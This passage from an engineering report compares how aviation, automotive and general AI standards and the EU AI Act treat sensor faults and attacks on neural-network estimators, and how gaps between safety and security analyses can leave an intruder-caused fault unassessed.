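| An intruder switched off the heater through the car's software | ISO/SAE 21434 | An analysis of how intruders could get in, and tests of the defences |

The network may receive the same grey image in all four cases, but the causes differ in frequency. A heater might break once in 100,000 hours, while some climates have humid mornings every week. A manufacturer that treated misted images only as a hardware fault would greatly underestimate how often they occur.

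ISO 26262 also defines "error" more broadly than Avižienis and colleagues do. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. By that definition, even the estimation error of a fault-free network counts as an error.

The limit of ten failures in a billion hours at level D applies to random hardware failures, such as a burnt-out chip, but not to badly trained weights, which are part of the design. The older road standards gave little other guidance on neural networks. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020. They noted that ISO 26262 did not address the peculiarities of machine learning, and that the provisional version of ISO 21448 had no strict criteria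 for adversarial examples or for inputs unlike the training data.

### Faulty readings in aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in the second version of its machine learning guidance, issued in March 2024, that aviation safety assessments usually treat only hardware as failing at random. Engineers estimate how often a sensor or processor will fail, but they don't assign a failure rate to software. Instead, they rely on strict development methods to keep mistakes out of it.

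For a learned component, EASA also asks the applicant to use performance measurements to estimate conservatively how often each type of failure will occur, if the safety assessment needs numbers. For an estimator, this would include λ₀, the rate of failures with healthy sensors. EASA acknowledges that linking such probabilities to safety analysis is difficult. One method it suggests starts from the network's error on its training data, but EASA warns that this method gives only averages, which can hide large errors.

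EASA's guidance divides sensor problems by type. For sensor noise, applicants test whether the network's output stays stable throughout its operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they designed the component. For snow and fog, they run robustness tests on unusual cases. The guidance mentions sensor failures as one reason the input may fall outside the domain. In that case, EASA expects a monitor that detects the problem and functions that keep the output usable or keep the aircraft safe without it.

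EASA suggests that such monitoring could be fairly simple for components with few inputs, compared with those that process images. A simple monitor can catch an accelerometer that suddenly reports 50 g. To catch a frozen one, the monitor also has to check whether the readings keep changing and whether they agree with those from other sensors.

EASA's guidance covers attacks in a separate part, on information security. The agency tells applicants to consider evasion attacks, in which small changes to the input greatly alter the output, as well as tampering with training data and attempts to learn how a network works by feeding it carefully chosen inputs. It adds that no known protection works in every case, and that a learned component's protection may weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology.

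The separation is incomplete because EASA's robustness tests include adversarial cases as well as snow and fog. EASA suggests using optimisation software to imitate an adversary, then adding the harmful inputs it finds to the training data. The security guidance refers to these same tests. A single search for harmful inputs can therefore help the security team see what an attacker might achieve and help the safety team find manoeuvres in which the estimator is fragile.

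EASA will initially not accept learned components at design assurance levels A and B, the levels for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Its reasons are limited operating experience and a lack of accepted methods for meeting some objectives at the highest levels. Level C normally goes with "major" failures, which European guidance for large aeroplanes allows about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. This limit applies to a failure's effect on the aircraft, whatever technology causes it, and EASA sets no separate limit for neural networks. By the rule of three, 300,000 failure-free hours would support the 10⁻⁵ figure, and 100 busy airliners could fly those hours in about a year.

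This guidance is not binding. EASA (2026) released a proposed third version for comment until 12 August 2026, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

SAE International, a US-based engineering body, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment, are writing a joint standard that separates faults from attacks more sharply. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation on the seventh draft, the first edition leaves out information security. It also goes only up to level C and covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service.

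The committee treats sensors as hardware that fails at random. It treats a trained network as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. An accelerometer would therefore have a failure rate for freezing, but the network would not have a failure rate. This makes it hard to classify 1 − C, the share of freezes that the network mishandles, as a hardware or software failure. The share depends on both the sensor's fault and the network's response, and a network can mishandle a few freezes without having a correctable defect. Engineers would have to account for this share in the safety assessment of the whole system.

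According to *WG-114*, EUROCAE's public listing for the working group, the standard was still a draft in late October 2026, and its target publication date had moved from June to 31 December 2026. A separate report on information security was also a draft, with the same target date.

### A general method for neural networks

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1 (2021) gives background, Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which include certified bounds, and Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3 for comment in December 2025.

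The draft's method resembles a fault-injection campaign. The tester lists the disturbances that the network is likely to meet, sets thresholds in advance, and measures performance with and without the disturbances. The draft's examples of disturbances include sensor degradation. The tester can use pairs of inputs that differ only in the disturbance, much as a faulty run should differ from its golden run only in the injected fault. Testers must also try meaningful combinations of disturbances, which could show how an overheated equipment bay affects several sensors at once.

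The draft offers several measures, including the drop in performance. A network counts as robust if the drop is below the threshold. Used alone, this measure can make a poor network look good, as the SensorFault-Bench results showed. Another measure is the percentage of tests failed. For an estimator, this equals 1 − C if the tester injects faults in realistic proportions and uses the same definition of failure. A tester can also estimate the probability of a failure and compare it with a preset limit.

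ISO/IEC measures adversarial robustness separately, as the share of inputs that a network misclassifies when an adversary may change them by up to a fixed amount. For an estimator, which outputs a quantity rather than a class, a tester would count the inputs for which the adversary can push the estimation error past the tolerance.

The draft sets no numerical pass mark because the right threshold depends on the use. This lets a manufacturer choose a lenient threshold and makes products harder to compare. To limit the risk of leniency, the draft requires testers to justify the threshold and set it before the assessment, so they can't adjust it to fit the results.

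### Two paragraphs of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15*, which the European Commission publishes online, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It addresses faults in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5.

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Manufacturers may achieve this through redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires the systems to withstand unauthorised outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against attacks such as tampered training data and adversarial examples.

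Evidence that satisfies one paragraph may not help much under the other. Suppose a system takes the middle reading from three pressure sensors, and each sensor has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given flight. At least two sensors will fail on about three flights in a million. This low rate is useful evidence of resilience to faults, but not of resilience to an intruder who controls the data link the sensors share, because the intruder can falsify all three readings at once.

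Article 15 sets no numerical target for faults or attacks. Manufacturers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The phrase "as resilient as possible", for example, is difficult to apply to an estimator because a manufacturer could almost always add another sensor or backup, and the provision does not specify how many are enough.

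These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure in the first group and medical devices in the second. A network that estimates pressure in a gas main for safety purposes could therefore be subject to the earlier date, and one that estimates blood pressure in a patient monitor to the later one.

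The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to the rules of their own industries. The 2026 regulation moves machinery into the same group. According to the legal commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules.

Article 108 of the AI Act connects the Act to aviation by amending the EU's basic aviation law (EASA, 2026). In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the Act that includes Article 15. Bailey (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

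### When an attack looks like a fault

Separate rules for faults and attacks help engineers avoid treating an attack as a random event, but they can also leave a gap between the safety and security teams.

An attack can go unassessed even when the safety and security teams both work carefully. Suppose an intruder freezes an aircraft's accelerometer readings just before a steep turn. The safety team may have tested freezes but given this case almost no weight, because accelerometers seldom freeze and the aircraft seldom turns steeply. The security team may have followed EASA's description of evasion attacks and searched only for small changes to the readings, which would exclude a freeze during a steep turn.

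Article 15 leaves less room for such a gap. The frozen reading is a fault under paragraph 4, whatever caused it. If the intruder timed the freeze to mislead the network, the reading is arguably also an adversarial example under paragraph 5, which does not limit the size of the change to the input.

A manufacturer can close the gap between its safety and security analyses by giving the security team the safety team's list of sensor faults. The security team can then work out which faults an intruder could cause, when, and in how many sensors at once. It can use the same simulator and fault models as the safety team, but it should look for the worst result the intruder could cause.

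The same ambiguity affects the records engineers use to estimate fault rates. A flight log may show the same flat line after a chip crash and after an intrusion. If investigators mistake an intrusion for a chip crash, the estimated fault rate will be too high and the intruder's way in will stay open. The opposite mistake will make the estimated fault rate too low, along with any failure rate engineers calculate from it.
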